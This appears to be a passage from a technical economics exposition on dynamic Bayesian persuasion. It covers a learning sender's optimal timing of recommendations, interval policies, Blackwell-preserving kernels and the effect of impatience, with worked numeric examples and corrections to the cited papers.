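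For the two-signal example with δ = 0.9, the solution is to recommend adoption at both dates:

| Date | Sender's posterior | Mass at start | Mass removed | Mass left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 12/13 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 1/13 | 0.312 | 0 | 0.312 |

The sender gets adoption at date 1 with probability 0.331 and at date 2 with probability 0.291, for a payoff of 0.331 + 0.9 × 0.291 = 0.593. Persuading as often as possible at date 1 would give her 0.532 at that date and nothing at date 2. Waiting until date 2 would give her 0.9 × 0.637 = 0.574.

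The split is better because the mass she holds back at 3/4 produces just enough surplus, at 12/13, for all the mass at 4/7 to adopt at date 2. If she held back more, the extra surplus would have to go to posteriors of 3/7, where each adoption uses about twice as much surplus (0.291, compared with 0.149 at 4/7).

No other policy does better. To see this, suppose the sender did not have to balance surplus and deficit at each date, but her payoff rose by 1.852 per unit of net surplus at date 1 and 3.565 at date 2, and fell at the same rates for a net deficit. An obedient policy never has a net deficit, so this change cannot lower its payoff. The sender can now choose the best option at each posterior separately. At 3/4, an immediate recommendation is worth 1 + 1.852 × 0.03 = 1.056, and waiting is worth 0.65 × (0.9 + 3.565 × 0.203), which is also 1.056. At 1/4, both options are worth 0.130. Each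 posterior has probability 1/2, so no obedient policy can give her more than (1.056 + 0.130)/2 = 0.593.

Arieli and colleagues give a different solution for this discount factor, with a date-1 adoption probability of 25/58, or 0.431. That policy is obedient, but it allows an adoption probability of at most 0.146 at date 2, so the sender's payoff is only 0.562. The 25/58 appears to be an arithmetic error. It does not affect their general results or their conclusion that a sender may do best to persuade partly now and partly later.

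Koh and colleagues solve their own stopping problem with prices of this kind. They put a price on the agent's willingness to continue at each moment, add the priced terms to the principal's payoff, and concavify the result. Most of the work is finding the prices.

### Why the state is a whole distribution

To plan from date t onward, the sender needs to know all of μₜ, not just the receivers' current belief. Suppose that belief is 1/2. If her own posterior is certainly 1/2, she cannot persuade anyone today. If it is 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, she can secure adoption with probability 0.532.

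The state she carries from one date to the next therefore contains one number for each of her possible posteriors. If she repeats a trial of fixed accuracy, only t + 1 posteriors are possible after t results, so a year of weekly results gives a program with 1,430 amounts to choose, which a computer solves easily. If every trial has a different accuracy, the number of posteriors can double with each result and exceed a million after 20. If the signals are continuous, as in the example with a uniformly distributed first posterior, the state is a function and has infinitely many dimensions.

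In the 2024 version of their paper, Arieli and colleagues describe the discounted problem as a special case of the model of Renault and colleagues, in which each possible posterior x of the sender is a state of the world. A receiver who knew that the sender's posterior was x would expect a payoff of (x − l)/(1 − l) from adopting. This connection helps only a little in finding the solution. Renault and colleagues prove that a simple rule, persuading as often as possible at each date, is always optimal with two states, but they construct an example with three states in which it fails. Most of their results for more than two states assume that random shocks redraw the state from a fixed distribution, regardless of its previous value. A Bayesian's posterior does not satisfy this assumption because it is a martingale.

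The size of the state also reflects the sender's choice of which mixture of posteriors to remove. With two possible posteriors, one on each side of the threshold, the obedience constraint fixes the proportions, so she chooses only how much to remove. With three or more, she can remove different mixtures that give the same probability of adoption today but leave her with different posteriors for tomorrow.

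### A ceiling on total adoption

The probability that the sender ever secures adoption is at most π/l, however she learns and whatever rule she follows. This is the same bound as for a fully informed sender at a single date. The probability that quality is high and she recommends adoption at date t is P(τ = t) × E[Xₜ | τ = t], which is at least l × P(τ = t). Summing over all dates gives the probability that quality is high and she ever recommends adoption, which cannot exceed π. The total probability of adoption therefore cannot exceed π/l. The argument holds for an infinite horizon and for any sequence wₜ.

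It also shows where a sender with imperfect evidence loses out. If the obedience constraint binds at every date, then

probability of adoption = (π − m)/l,

where m is the probability that the product is good but she never recommends it. A fully informed sender recommends every good product, so m is zero. A sender who is still learning passes over some good products by mistake, and each one costs her 1/l adoptions, or about 1.39 when l = 0.72. She loses the product itself as well as the bad ones that she could have recommended along with it.

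Suppose she repeats a trial with accuracy 3/4, starting from a prior of 1/2, and makes her recommendation after a fixed number of results. The highest probability of adoption she can reach is then:

| Results seen | Highest probability of adoption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.668 |
| 5 | 0.684 |
| Quality known for certain | 0.694 |

With five results, the sender gets within about one percentage point of the ceiling. But at δ = 0.9, adoption at date 5 is worth only 0.656, so her payoff would be 0.449, less than she would get by persuading at date 1.

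The same reasoning limits the total probability of adoption by each date. The sender's average posterior is at least l across the cases in which she recommends adoption at date 1. Her posterior in each case may change by date 2, but the average stays the same because posteriors are a martingale. Her average posterior at date t is therefore at least l across all the cases in which she has recommended adoption by then, and the total probability of these cases cannot exceed what she could achieve with a single recommendation at t that uses all her evidence so far. Renault and colleagues use a similar bound for each round of their model.

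In the two-signal example, these limits are 0.532 for date 1 and 0.637 for date 2. The sender can reach either limit but not both. If she reaches 0.532 at date 1, the only posteriors left are 1/4, so she can persuade nobody at date 2.

The sender could get 0.532 at date 1 and 0.637 at date 2 if she spoke to each date's receivers privately and they could not see what earlier receivers had heard or done. With a tenth of the receivers at date 1 and nine-tenths at date 2, she would get 0.1 × 0.532 + 0.9 × 0.637 = 0.627, compared with 0.593 under public disclosure. When disclosure is public, she cannot use the same favourable evidence to persuade receivers at date 1 and then combine it differently to persuade those at date 2.

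## Which beliefs to use for adoption

Several mixtures of posteriors can give the sender the same probability of adoption today, so she must choose among them. Arieli and colleagues show that, for a wide class of evidence, she should use the posteriors closest to the threshold l and save the extreme ones for later.

### The greedy policy

A sender who cares only about today wants to recommend adoption on the largest mass of posteriors whose average is at least l. She recommends it at every posterior above l, then adds posteriors below l until the average falls to l. She starts with the highest of these because they lower the average least. This *greedy policy* has a cutoff. She always recommends adoption above it, never below it, and at the cutoff itself with whatever probability makes the average exactly l.

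Suppose the sender repeats a trial of accuracy 3/4, starting from a prior of 1/2, and the threshold for adoption is 0.72. After two results, her posterior is 9/10 with probability 0.3125, 1/2 with probability 0.375 and 1/10 with probability 0.3125. Recommending adoption at 9/10 creates a surplus over the threshold of 0.3125 × (0.9 − 0.72) = 0.056. Recommending it at 1/2 uses up 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 of surplus per unit of probability, so the surplus covers 0.256 of the 0.375 there. The greedy policy therefore has its cutoff at 1/2, where she recommends adoption with probability 0.68, and the total probability of adoption is 0.568.

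With several dates, she repeats this calculation at each date on the mass that remains. At the last date she should always be greedy, because unused mass is then worthless. The drawback of being greedy earlier is that it uses every posterior above the threshold, so surplus at the next date can come only from posteriors that start at or below the cutoff and rise.

### The interval policy

A sender who wants less adoption today than the greedy policy would produce must choose which probability mass to hold back. Under an *interval policy*, she recommends adoption at every posterior strictly inside an interval around l and at none outside it, and she may randomise at the endpoints. She chooses the endpoints so that the average posterior given a recommendation is exactly l. The greedy policy is the interval policy whose upper endpoint is the highest posterior she can hold.

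The best policy for the two-signal example with δ = 0.9 has this form at both dates. At date 1 the interval runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and the sender randomises at both endpoints. At date 2 it runs from 4/7 to 12/13, and she always recommends adoption at both endpoints.

For every probability of adoption up to the greedy one, there is exactly one interval policy. If the mass is lined up from the lowest posterior to the highest, an interval policy uses one unbroken slice of the line, with an average equal to the threshold l. The smallest slices lie right at the threshold. Moving the lower end of a slice down reduces its average, so the upper end has to move up by a definite amount to bring the average back to l. The lower end therefore determines the upper end, and the slice grows continuously as the lower end moves down, until the upper end reaches the top of the line and the slice is the greedy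 policy. Every size between zero and the greedy total thus occurs exactly once. If an end of the slice falls within a lump of mass at a single posterior, the slice contains only part of the lump, and the sender randomises there.

When the posterior is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sender secures adoption with probability α by recommending it for the slice of posteriors between l − α/2 and l + α/2. With l = 0.72 and α = 0.2, the slice runs from 0.62 to 0.82. The largest possible α is 2(1 − l) = 0.56, which gives the greedy interval from 0.44 to 1.

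The argument also shows that a sender who persuades slightly more often today keeps every belief in her original interval and adds some at both ends.

Under the interval policy in the uniform example with α = 0.2, the sender says nothing today when she is 95 percent sure that the product is good, even though she recommends it when she is 65 percent sure. She waits because a posterior of 0.95 carries a surplus of 0.23, which she can use tomorrow to win adoption in doubtful cases. Posteriors near the threshold carry almost no surplus or deficit, so she gives up little by using them now.

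### The least informative mass

Interval policies are useful because they spend as little information as possible. Arieli and colleagues prove that, among all the available masses of a given size with average l, the interval mass is the least informative in the Blackwell order. (The order applies to two masses with the same total and the same average once we scale each up to a probability distribution.)

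If the sender wants adoption with probability 0.3 after two results in the repeated trial, the interval policy uses the posteriors on either side of the threshold, 9/10 and 1/2. She could instead pair 9/10 with 1/10 and leave out 1/2.

| Posterior | Mass available | Interval policy uses | Alternative uses | Interval policy keeps | Alternative keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0.3125 | 0.1650 | 0.2325 | 0.1475 | 0.0800 |
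| 1/2 | 0.3750 | 0.1350 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.3750 |
| 1/10 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.3125 | 0.2450 |

Both policies use a total mass of 0.3 with an average posterior of 0.72. The alternative uses 0.0675 more at each extreme and 0.135 less in the middle, so the mass it uses is a mean-preserving spread of the mass the interval policy uses. The mass it keeps differs by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so it is less spread out.

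When another result arrives, a sender who has followed the interval policy can secure adoption with a further probability of 0.332, compared with 0.310 after the alternative. The interval policy brings her total probability of adoption to 0.632, which is the most she could achieve by waiting for all three results. In this case, persuading one date early with probability 0.30 does not lower the total.

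The general proof uses another description of the Blackwell order, which probabilists call the convex order. One distribution is more informative than another with the same mean if and only if it gives every convex function at least as high an average. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so splitting a posterior in two never lowers the function's average. *On the stability of proximal operators in Wasserstein spaces* (2026) uses this as the definition and states that it is equivalent to spreading the less informative distribution with a kernel that preserves the mean. Leskelä and Vihola (2014) give the same equivalence for random variables in *Conditional convex orders and measurable martingale couplings*. X is less informative than Y if and only if they can be given a joint distribution in which X is the expected value of Y given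 X.

For any convex function f, the straight line through its graph at the two ends of the interval lies on or above f between the ends and on or below f outside them. Any other available mass with the same size and average as the interval mass can differ from it only by having less inside the interval and more outside, because the interval mass already includes everything strictly inside. Since their sizes and averages match, the two masses give the line the same total. But any mass the other one replaces comes from points where f is on or below the line and goes to points where f is on or above it, so the other mass gives f at least as large a total. This holds for every convex f, so the other mass is at least as informative. Arieli and colleagues reach the same result by comparing integrals of cumulative distribution functions.

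### Kernels that preserve an advantage

If the sender uses the least informative mass today, she keeps the most informative remainder. This helps her only if that remainder is still the most informative after tomorrow's evidence arrives. It might not be, because under the kernel a sender who knows little could receive more evidence than one who knows a lot.

A kernel is *Blackwell-preserving* if, whenever one distribution of posteriors is more informative than another today, applying the kernel to both leaves the first at least as informative tomorrow. In other words, if every decision maker prefers one body of evidence to another before the next signal, they all still prefer it afterward.

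To tell whether a kernel is Blackwell-preserving, it is enough to check splits of one belief into two, instead of every pair of distributions. The kernel is Blackwell-preserving if and only if, whenever a belief x is split into two beliefs x′ and x″ that average back to x, applying the kernel to the split gives a result at least as informative as applying it to x. Arieli and colleagues derive this from Choquet's theorem, which implies that any spreading of a belief is a mixture of splits into two. When the sender can hold only certain beliefs, only splits among those beliefs need checking.

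The test has an equivalent form that is often easier to use. For a convex function f, let g(x) be the expected value of f at tomorrow's posterior when today's posterior is x. The kernel is Blackwell-preserving if and only if g is convex whenever f is. The average of f over tomorrow's posteriors equals the average of g over today's, so if g is convex, a more informative distribution today gives f a higher average tomorrow. Conversely, if the kernel passes the two-point test, g(x) is no higher than the weighted average of g(x′) and g(x″), so g is convex.

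Choosing f(x) = x² gives a quick way to detect a kernel that fails. Write m(x) for the expected squared movement of a belief that starts at x. The martingale property gives g(x) = x² + m(x). Convexity then requires that, for beliefs at equal distances d on either side of x,

m(x) − ½[m(x − d) + m(x + d)] ≤ d².

So evidence may move a middle belief further than it moves the beliefs on either side, but only by a limited amount.

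Arieli and colleagues give an example that violates the limit. A sender with posterior 1/2 will learn the quality for certain tomorrow, while a sender with posterior 1/4 or 3/4 will learn nothing more. Then m(1/2) = 1/4 and m(1/4) = m(3/4) = 0, but d² is only 1/16. The sender whose belief has moved to 1/4 or 3/4 is better informed today than one at 1/2, but will be less informed tomorrow.

### Evidence that passes the test

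Signals whose errors are independent given the quality always produce Blackwell-preserving kernels. If two people start with the same belief x, and the first sees an extra test before both see the same new signal, the first ends up knowing everything the second knows plus the test result. Her posterior is therefore at least as informative. Because the errors are independent, the new signal's accuracy does not depend on the result of the extra test, so the same kernel correctly describes how the signal changes each person's belief.

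In the two-signal example, a person who sees only the second signal, with accuracy 4/5, moves from a belief of 1/2 to 4/5 or 1/5. A person who sees both signals ends at 12/13, 4/7, 3/7 or 1/13. The two posteriors that follow a favourable second signal average to (0.325 × 12/13 + 0.175 × 4/7)/0.5 = 4/5, and the other two average to 1/5. As expected, the distribution of beliefs after both signals is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the distribution after the second signal alone.

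Random walks on a grid pass for a different reason. They cannot skip a grid point. Suppose one sender's belief is at a grid point zᵢ, and another sender's belief has already split to two grid points, one below zᵢ and one above. A single step takes the first sender only to the neighbours of zᵢ, which lie no further out than the second sender's two points. After that step, the first sender therefore has at most the information that the second had before it. The second sender's own step can only add to her information, so she remains at least as well informed.

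Walks on evenly spaced grids need this argument. They require evidence whose accuracy changes with the sender's belief, so the argument from independent signals does not cover them. Both arguments cover repeated trials of fixed accuracy.

Many trials do not fit either description exactly. A vaccine's effectiveness is a percentage, and a receiver may want to know how likely it is to exceed some level. Suppose a treatment succeeds at the same unknown rate for every patient, with a uniform prior on the rate between 0 and 1, and call the treatment good if the rate is above 1/2. The belief that it is good starts at 1/2, and the first patient's result moves it to 3/4 after a success or 1/4 after a failure. After one success and one failure, the belief is back at 1/2, but the third result moves it only to 11/16 or 5/16. Even given that the treatment is good, the results are not independent, because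 an early success suggests that the rate is well above 1/2.

Bayraktar and Wang (2026) cover this case in *Convex order and preservation of convexity for Bayesian posterior updates*. They consider observations from a one-parameter exponential family, which includes success-or-failure results, Poisson counts and measurements with normal errors, and they allow almost any prior distribution for the unknown parameter. They prove that the expected value of a convex function of the future posterior is convex in the current posterior, which is the condition for a Blackwell-preserving kernel. They also prove that if two people have the same posterior, the one with fewer observations faces the more spread-out update. In the example, the movement from 1/2 is 1/4 at the start and 3/16 after two patients, so the kernel changes from date to date. The theorem on interval policies allows this.

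Bayraktar and Wang wanted the result for problems about when to stop collecting data. Economists and statisticians solve such problems backward from the last date, and at each date they want to use the fact that better information raises the value of continuing. That step is valid only if the value remains a convex function of the belief after each round of updating. The sender's problem has the same requirement, except that she compares whole distributions of posteriors.

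### The theorem and its proof

Arieli and colleagues prove that some interval policy is optimal for the sender if every kernel is Blackwell-preserving. Their proof takes an arbitrary policy and constructs an interval policy that matches its probability of adoption at every date.

We call the arbitrary policy the rival and denote its masses by ν′₁, ν′₂ and so on. Each has average l, since an optimal policy uses up its surplus. We write a ⪯ b when masses a and b have the same total and average and b is at least as informative as a.

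At date 1 both policies start from the same mass μ₁. The interval policy uses the interval mass ν₁ with the same total as ν′₁. Since interval masses are the least informative, ν₁ ⪯ ν′₁.

The remainders have the opposite order. In terms of integrals, ν₁ ⪯ ν′₁ means that

∫₀ˣ ν₁([0, y]) dy ≤ ∫₀ˣ ν′₁([0, y]) dy for every x between 0 and 1,

where ν₁([0, y]) is the mass at posteriors up to y. Subtracting both sides from the same integral for μ₁ gives

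∫₀ˣ (μ₁ − ν₁)([0, y]) dy ≥ ∫₀ˣ (μ₁ − ν′₁)([0, y]) dy for every x,

so μ₁ − ν′₁ ⪯ μ₁ − ν₁. (Arieli and colleagues print both inequalities with the sign reversed. The slip does not affect their conclusion.) Using the least informative mass leaves the most informative remainder, as in the table for the repeated trial.

Between dates 1 and 2, the kernel acts on the mass remaining under each policy. The kernel preserves the Blackwell order, so the interval policy starts date 2 with a mass μ₂ at least as informative as the rival policy's mass μ′₂.

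From date 2 onward, the two policies start from different masses, so the sender cannot directly compare what they use. She first imitates the rival policy. Because μ₂ is at least as informative as μ′₂, each posterior in μ′₂ splits into posteriors in μ₂ that average back to it. Whenever the rival uses mass at a posterior x, the sender uses the pieces that mass splits into. These pieces form a mass ψ with the same total and average l as ν′₂, and ψ is available to her because the pieces all belong to μ₂. The mass she keeps, μ₂ − ψ, consists of the pieces of what the rival keeps, so it is at least as informative as the rival's remainder.

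She then improves on the imitation. She replaces ψ with the interval mass ν₂ of the same total, which is no more informative than ψ, so by the subtraction argument she keeps at least as much information. Altogether,

μ′₂ − ν′₂ ⪯ μ₂ − ψ ⪯ μ₂ − ν₂.

The kernel preserves this order between dates, so she starts date 3 at least as well informed as the rival, and the same steps apply at every later date. Both policies lead to adoption with the same probability at each date, so they give the same payoff. The sender can therefore consider only interval policies without lowering her payoff.

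The construction matches the rival's probability of adoption at every date, so it doesn't depend on the weights wₜ and works for any degree of impatience. With infinitely many dates, Arieli and colleagues still have to show that a best interval policy exists. They take a sequence of interval policies whose payoffs approach the highest possible payoff and describe each policy by the positions of its slices. Some subsequence of these positions converges at every date, and the limit is an interval policy that attains the highest payoff.

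The theorem does not imply that every optimal policy is an interval policy. If the second of two signals reveals the quality, any mixture of date-1 posteriors with average l does as well as the interval mixture of the same size. A mixture that secures adoption with probability a uses good products with total probability la. The remaining good products have probability π − la, and at date 2 the sender, who then knows the quality, can turn them into an adoption probability of π/l − a.

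### What remains to choose

The theorem determines which beliefs the sender uses once she has decided how often to persuade, but not how often she should persuade at each date. That depends on her impatience and on the quality of later evidence.

The problem is still much smaller than before. For a year of weekly results from a trial of fixed accuracy, the linear program had 1,430 amounts to choose, and now there are 52, one for each week. The reduction is greater when posteriors are continuous, because at each date the sender chooses a single number instead of choosing among infinitely many mixtures. The numbers are still linked, because the mass she uses at one date limits how much she can use at every later date.

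The theorem also helps judge a policy without solving the program. With a threshold of 0.72, a sender who recommends adoption at posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 but not at 0.5 reveals more information than she needs to. If her evidence passes the test, she can achieve the same probability of adoption with a less extreme mixture and be at least as well placed at every later date.

### When the theorem fails

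If the kernel is not Blackwell-preserving, the best policy may use a low and a high belief for adoption at a given date but not one between them. Arieli and colleagues give an example with two dates, a threshold of l = 2/3 and a payoff of w₂ = 3/4 for adoption at date 2. The sender's first posterior is 1/3 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 3/4 with probability 4/7. She learns the quality for certain at date 2 if this posterior is 1/2, and learns nothing more otherwise.

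Research programmes can produce signals that are not independent given the quality. For example, a laboratory might order a large follow-up study only when its first results are inconclusive, and otherwise close the project. The accuracy of the second signal then depends on the first result.

The mass at 3/4 has a surplus of 4/7 × 1/12 = 1/21, and the mass at 1/2 has a deficit of 2/7 × 1/6 = 1/21. These cancel, so the greedy policy uses all the mass at both posteriors and leads to adoption with probability 6/7. Every smaller interval policy uses the same fraction of the mass at each posterior. If the sender holds back a fraction β ≤ 1/2 of the greedy mass, her payoff is 6/7 − 3β/28, and it keeps falling as β rises above 1/2. The best interval policy is therefore the greedy one, with a payoff of 6/7, or about 0.857.

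She does better by pairing 3/4 with 1/3. The mass at 1/3 has a deficit of 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21, which the surplus at 3/4 covers exactly, so she secures adoption at date 1 with probability 5/7. She waits with the remaining mass of 2/7 at 1/2. At date 2, half of it has moved to 1 and half to 0. The mass of 1/7 at 1 has a surplus that covers a mass of 1/14 at 0, which adds a 3/14 probability of adoption. Her payoff is 5/7 + 3/4 × 3/14 = 7/8, or 0.875.

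| Mass used at 1/3 | Mass used at 1/2 | Mass used at 3/4 | Adoption at date 1 | Adoption at date 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 0 | 0.857 |
| 1/7 | 0 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 3/14 | 0.875 |
| 1/14 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 11/14 | 1/7 | 0.893 |

Arieli and colleagues stop at a payoff of 7/8, which is enough to prove their point, but the policy in the last row achieves 25/28. At date 1, the sender uses half of the mass at 1/3 and half of the mass at 1/2. At date 2, the half she kept at 1/2 yields a mass of 1/14 at 1, and its surplus covers the 1/14 still at 1/3. No policy does better, which can be checked as in the two-signal example, using multipliers on surplus of 9/4 at date 1 and 3/2 at date 2. This is not an interval policy either, because an interval that reaches down to 1/3 would have to include all the mass at 1/2.

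In the 2024 version of their paper, Arieli and colleagues explain why the sender gains by passing over the middle belief. If she will soon learn much more at some posteriors and little at others, she may want to persuade now at those where she will learn little. Waiting at 1/3 brings her no new evidence, whereas waiting at 1/2 turns a doubtful case into a certain success or a certain failure. A posterior's distance from the threshold measures how much using it makes persuasion harder today, but not how valuable it would be tomorrow. Here the sender must consider that future value when choosing which beliefs to use, whereas with Blackwell-preserving kernels she can ignore it.

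Arieli and colleagues conclude that the condition is necessary, meaning that the theorem would be false without it. But interval policies can still be optimal when the kernel fails the test. With the same kernel and the same first posteriors, for example, the greedy policy is optimal whenever w₂ is 1/2 or less, because adoption at date 2 is then worth too little to justify holding back the mass at 1/2. The theorem does not apply to a sender whose evidence fails the test, so that sender has to solve the linear program.

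### Intervals when the receiver has private information

Interval rules also arise in a problem with no learning over time. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a sender who knows a product's quality exactly and discloses information once. The receiver has private information that makes him more or less optimistic about the product. They assume that he is more likely to be optimistic when quality is higher, in the monotone likelihood ratio sense. They prove that under the best policy each type of receiver accepts when quality lies in an interval, and that this interval contains the interval of any less optimistic type.

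In one example, an online platform sells a product whose quality s is uniform between 0 and 1, and a customer gains s − 3/4 by buying it. The customer has private information that makes him optimistic with probability s and pessimistic otherwise. If he had no private information, the platform would reveal only whether quality was above 1/2. Because he does, the platform does best to send one message when quality is roughly between 0.66 and 0.88, which persuades both types to buy. It sends another when quality is roughly between 0.45 and 0.66 or above 0.88, which persuades only the optimistic type. The probability of a sale is about 0.45, compared with 0.375 if the platform aimed every message at both types.

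Part of the reasoning is the same as for the learning sender. For a given total gain to the receiver from good products, or a given total loss from bad ones, the platform makes the most sales by choosing products close to the threshold. The rest depends on the differences between the types. The platform has to leave some products out of the message that persuades the pessimistic type. Leaving out the very best reduces the message's appeal to him the least, because he thinks they are unlikely. Leaving out the very worst makes the message only slightly more attractive to the optimistic type, who thinks those are unlikely.

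Both senders thus keep the extreme cases out of the recommendation that persuades everyone, and rely on further information to sort them. The learning sender waits for her next signal, and the platform relies on what the customer already knows. Guo and Shmaya's condition restricts how the receiver's information relates to quality, whereas a Blackwell-preserving kernel restricts how the sender's own evidence accumulates. Guo, Hao and Shi (2025), in *Optimal discriminatory disclosure*, also find nested intervals, under some regularity conditions, for a seller who both sets prices and discloses information to a buyer of two possible types.

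## How impatience and later evidence set the amount of early adoption

With two dates, the interval theorem reduces the sender's problem to choosing the probability of adoption at date 1. At date 2 she is greedy with whatever remains. Adoption is worth 1 to her at date 1 and w₂ at date 2, where w₂ falls as she becomes more impatient. Arieli and colleagues give two examples that can be solved by hand. In both, impatience favours early adoption. As the date-2 evidence improves, early adoption first falls and then rises.

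### Three degrees of patience

In the two-signal sequence, with accuracies of 3/4 and 4/5 and a threshold of 0.72, let a be the probability of adoption at date 1. To leave receivers exactly at the threshold, the sender induces 94 percent of her early adoptions when her posterior is 3/4 and 6 percent when it is 1/4, since 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.72. The largest possible a is the greedy amount, 25/47.

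The second signal then spreads the remaining mass over four posteriors.

| Posterior at date 2 | Mass available | Surplus (+) or deficit (−) per unit of mass |
|---|---|---|
| 12/13 | 0.325 − 0.611a | +0.203 |
| 4/7 | 0.175 − 0.021a | −0.149 |
| 3/7 | 0.175 − 0.329a | −0.291 |
| 1/13 | 0.325 − 0.039a | −0.643 |

The sender recommends adoption on all the mass at 12/13, which gives her a surplus of 0.066 − 0.12408a. She spends it first at 4/7, where it goes furthest. Covering all the mass there takes 0.026 − 0.00312a, which leaves 0.04 − 0.12096a for the mass at 3/7. This remainder is positive as long as a is below 0.04/0.12096 = 125/378, or about 0.331. Adding up the mass she uses gives the probability of adoption at date 2:

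- 65/102 − (89/85)a if a is at most 125/378,
- 10/13 − (94/65)a if a is between 125/378 and 25/47.

Her payoff is a plus w₂ times this probability. Plotted against a, her payoff is two straight lines that meet at 125/378, so the best a is always 0, 125/378 or 25/47. Below 125/378, each extra percentage point of adoption at date 1 reduces adoption at date 2 by 89/85 (about 1.047) points, so increasing a raises her payoff if w₂ is below 85/89. Above 125/378, the reduction is 94/65 (about 1.446) points, so increasing a raises her payoff only if w₂ is below 65/94.

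| Policy | Adoption at date 1 | Adoption at date 2 | Total | Best when w₂ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 25/47 = 0.532 | 0 | 0.532 | below 0.691 |
| Middle | 125/378 = 0.331 | 55/189 = 0.291 | 0.622 | between 0.691 and 0.955 |
| Silent at date 1 | 0 | 65/102 = 0.637 | 0.637 | above 0.955 |

Arieli and colleagues report a lower cutoff of 0.618, but this calculation gives 0.691. At w₂ = 0.65, which lies between these values, the greedy policy yields 0.532 and the middle policy yields 0.520.

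If w₂ is the share of receivers who arrive at date 2, the sender should be greedy when more than about 31 percent of receivers arrive at date 1, and silent when fewer than about 4.5 percent do. Even slight impatience makes her want some early adoption, because silence raises total adoption by only 1.5 percentage points over the middle policy and delays all adoption to date 2.

A more patient sender never wants more early adoption than a less patient one, and this holds beyond the example. More adoption today always means less tomorrow, and a higher w₂ gives tomorrow's adoption more weight in her payoff.

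### What the sender gains by waiting

The figures of 1.047 and 1.446 have the same explanation. Suppose the sender gives up one percentage point of adoption at date 1. The cases she holds back have an average posterior of l, and because beliefs are a martingale, their average is still l at date 2. She could then recommend adoption in all of them and recover the full point without using any surplus from elsewhere. If that were the best she could do, she would gain nothing from the delay.

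She can do better if the new evidence shows that some of these cases are poor. Let m be the marginal posterior at date 2, the least favourable one at which she would spend her last bit of surplus. If a held-back case has fallen to a posterior x below m, she drops it. This loses one adoption but saves l − x of surplus, which pays for (l − x)/(l − m) adoptions at m. Her net gain is (m − x)/(l − m). Averaging over all the cases she held back, one point of early adoption costs

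1 + E[(m − X₂)⁺]/(l − m)

points at date 2, where (m − X₂)⁺ is the amount by which a case has fallen below m, or zero if it has not. The second term is the *premium for waiting*, the only thing that can compensate her for the delay. She should add to early adoption as long as w₂ times the whole expression is below 1.

In the two-signal sequence, one point held back splits into 0.611 points at a posterior of 12/13, 0.021 at 4/7, 0.329 at 3/7 and 0.039 at 1/13. If the sender has used a lot of mass at date 1, her marginal posterior is 4/7, so she drops the cases at 3/7 and 1/13, and the premium is 0.446. If she has used little, she has enough surplus to recommend adoption down to 3/7, so she drops only the cases at 1/13, and the premium is 0.047. A sender who is short of surplus can therefore make better use of held-back evidence, which is why the last early adoptions sacrifice more of the value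 of waiting than the first.

The premium disappears if the second signal is uninformative, with an accuracy of 1/2. The cases the sender held back then keep the same posteriors, so none falls below the posteriors she was already willing to use. Waiting just moves adoption from one date to the other, one for one.

It also disappears if the second signal is perfect, because the sender's total then reaches the ceiling of 0.694 regardless of how much adoption she secures at date 1. Her marginal posterior is zero, and no product's posterior can be lower. If she holds back a point of early adoption, she learns which of those products were bad, but she can only use the surplus she saves to recommend other products that she also knows to be bad. So with either signal, the greedy policy is optimal for every w₂, as Arieli and colleagues state. At w₂ = 1, other policies do equally well.

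Between these extremes, the best policy changes unevenly with the accuracy of the second signal. In the next table, the first signal's accuracy is still 3/4, the threshold is still 0.72, and w₂ = 0.9.

| Accuracy of second signal | Adoption at date 1 | Adoption at date 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.532 | 0 | 0.532 |
| 0.70 | 0.532 | 0 | 0.532 |
| 0.76 | 0.191 | 0.383 | 0.535 |
| 0.80 | 0.331 | 0.291 | 0.593 |
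| 0.85 | 0.461 | 0.199 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.532 | 0.147 | 0.664 |
| 1.00 | 0.532 | 0.163 | 0.678 |

When the second signal's accuracy is at most 3/4, the first signal is at least as informative as the second. A favourable result followed by an unfavourable one therefore leaves the sender no more pessimistic than the reverse order, so she has no reason to replace cases of the first kind with cases of the second. The only cases worth dropping are the few she took at a belief of 1/4 whose belief then falls further, and the premium stays below 0.07.

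Once the second signal is stronger than the first, it becomes worth dropping cases where the second contradicts a favourable first result. At an accuracy of about 0.758, the premium at the greedy policy passes the 1/9 that a sender with w₂ = 0.9 requires, and early adoption falls abruptly from 0.532 to about 0.19.

From there, early adoption rises again because the doubtful cases need less and less help. At an accuracy of 0.85, an unfavourable result followed by a favourable one gives a posterior of 0.654, not far below the threshold. A small reserve of strong cases is then enough to bring all of these cases up to the threshold, and the sender can use the rest of her strong cases at date 1.

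At an accuracy of 54/61, or about 0.885, the posterior after this sequence reaches 0.72 without a reserve, so the greedy policy becomes optimal again for every w₂. Just below that accuracy, a reserve is very valuable. At 0.88, the first point of early adoption that a greedy sender gives up gains her more than 15 points at date 2.

The sender's payoff never falls as the second signal improves, since she could always add noise to a better signal. But the advantage of waiting over persuading now rises and falls.

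### When later evidence may settle the question

In the second example, the first posterior is uniformly distributed, and the second signal reveals the quality with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing. The single number q measures how informative the later evidence is, and there is a formula for the best amount of early adoption.

Let α be the probability of adoption at date 1, which is at most 2(1 − l). The sender uses the posteriors from l − α/2 to l + α/2, and the remaining good products have total probability 1/2 − lα.

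At date 2, the signal reveals a share q of these good products, and they have a combined surplus of q(1 − l)(1/2 − lα). For the other cases, nothing has changed except that their density is now 1 − q. They still have a gap where the slice was. Let x̂ be the lowest posterior at which she recommends adoption at date 2. Setting her total surplus equal to her total deficit gives

q(1 − l)(1/2 − lα) + ½(1 − q)[(1 − l)² − α²/4] = ½(1 − q)[(l − x̂)² − α²/4].

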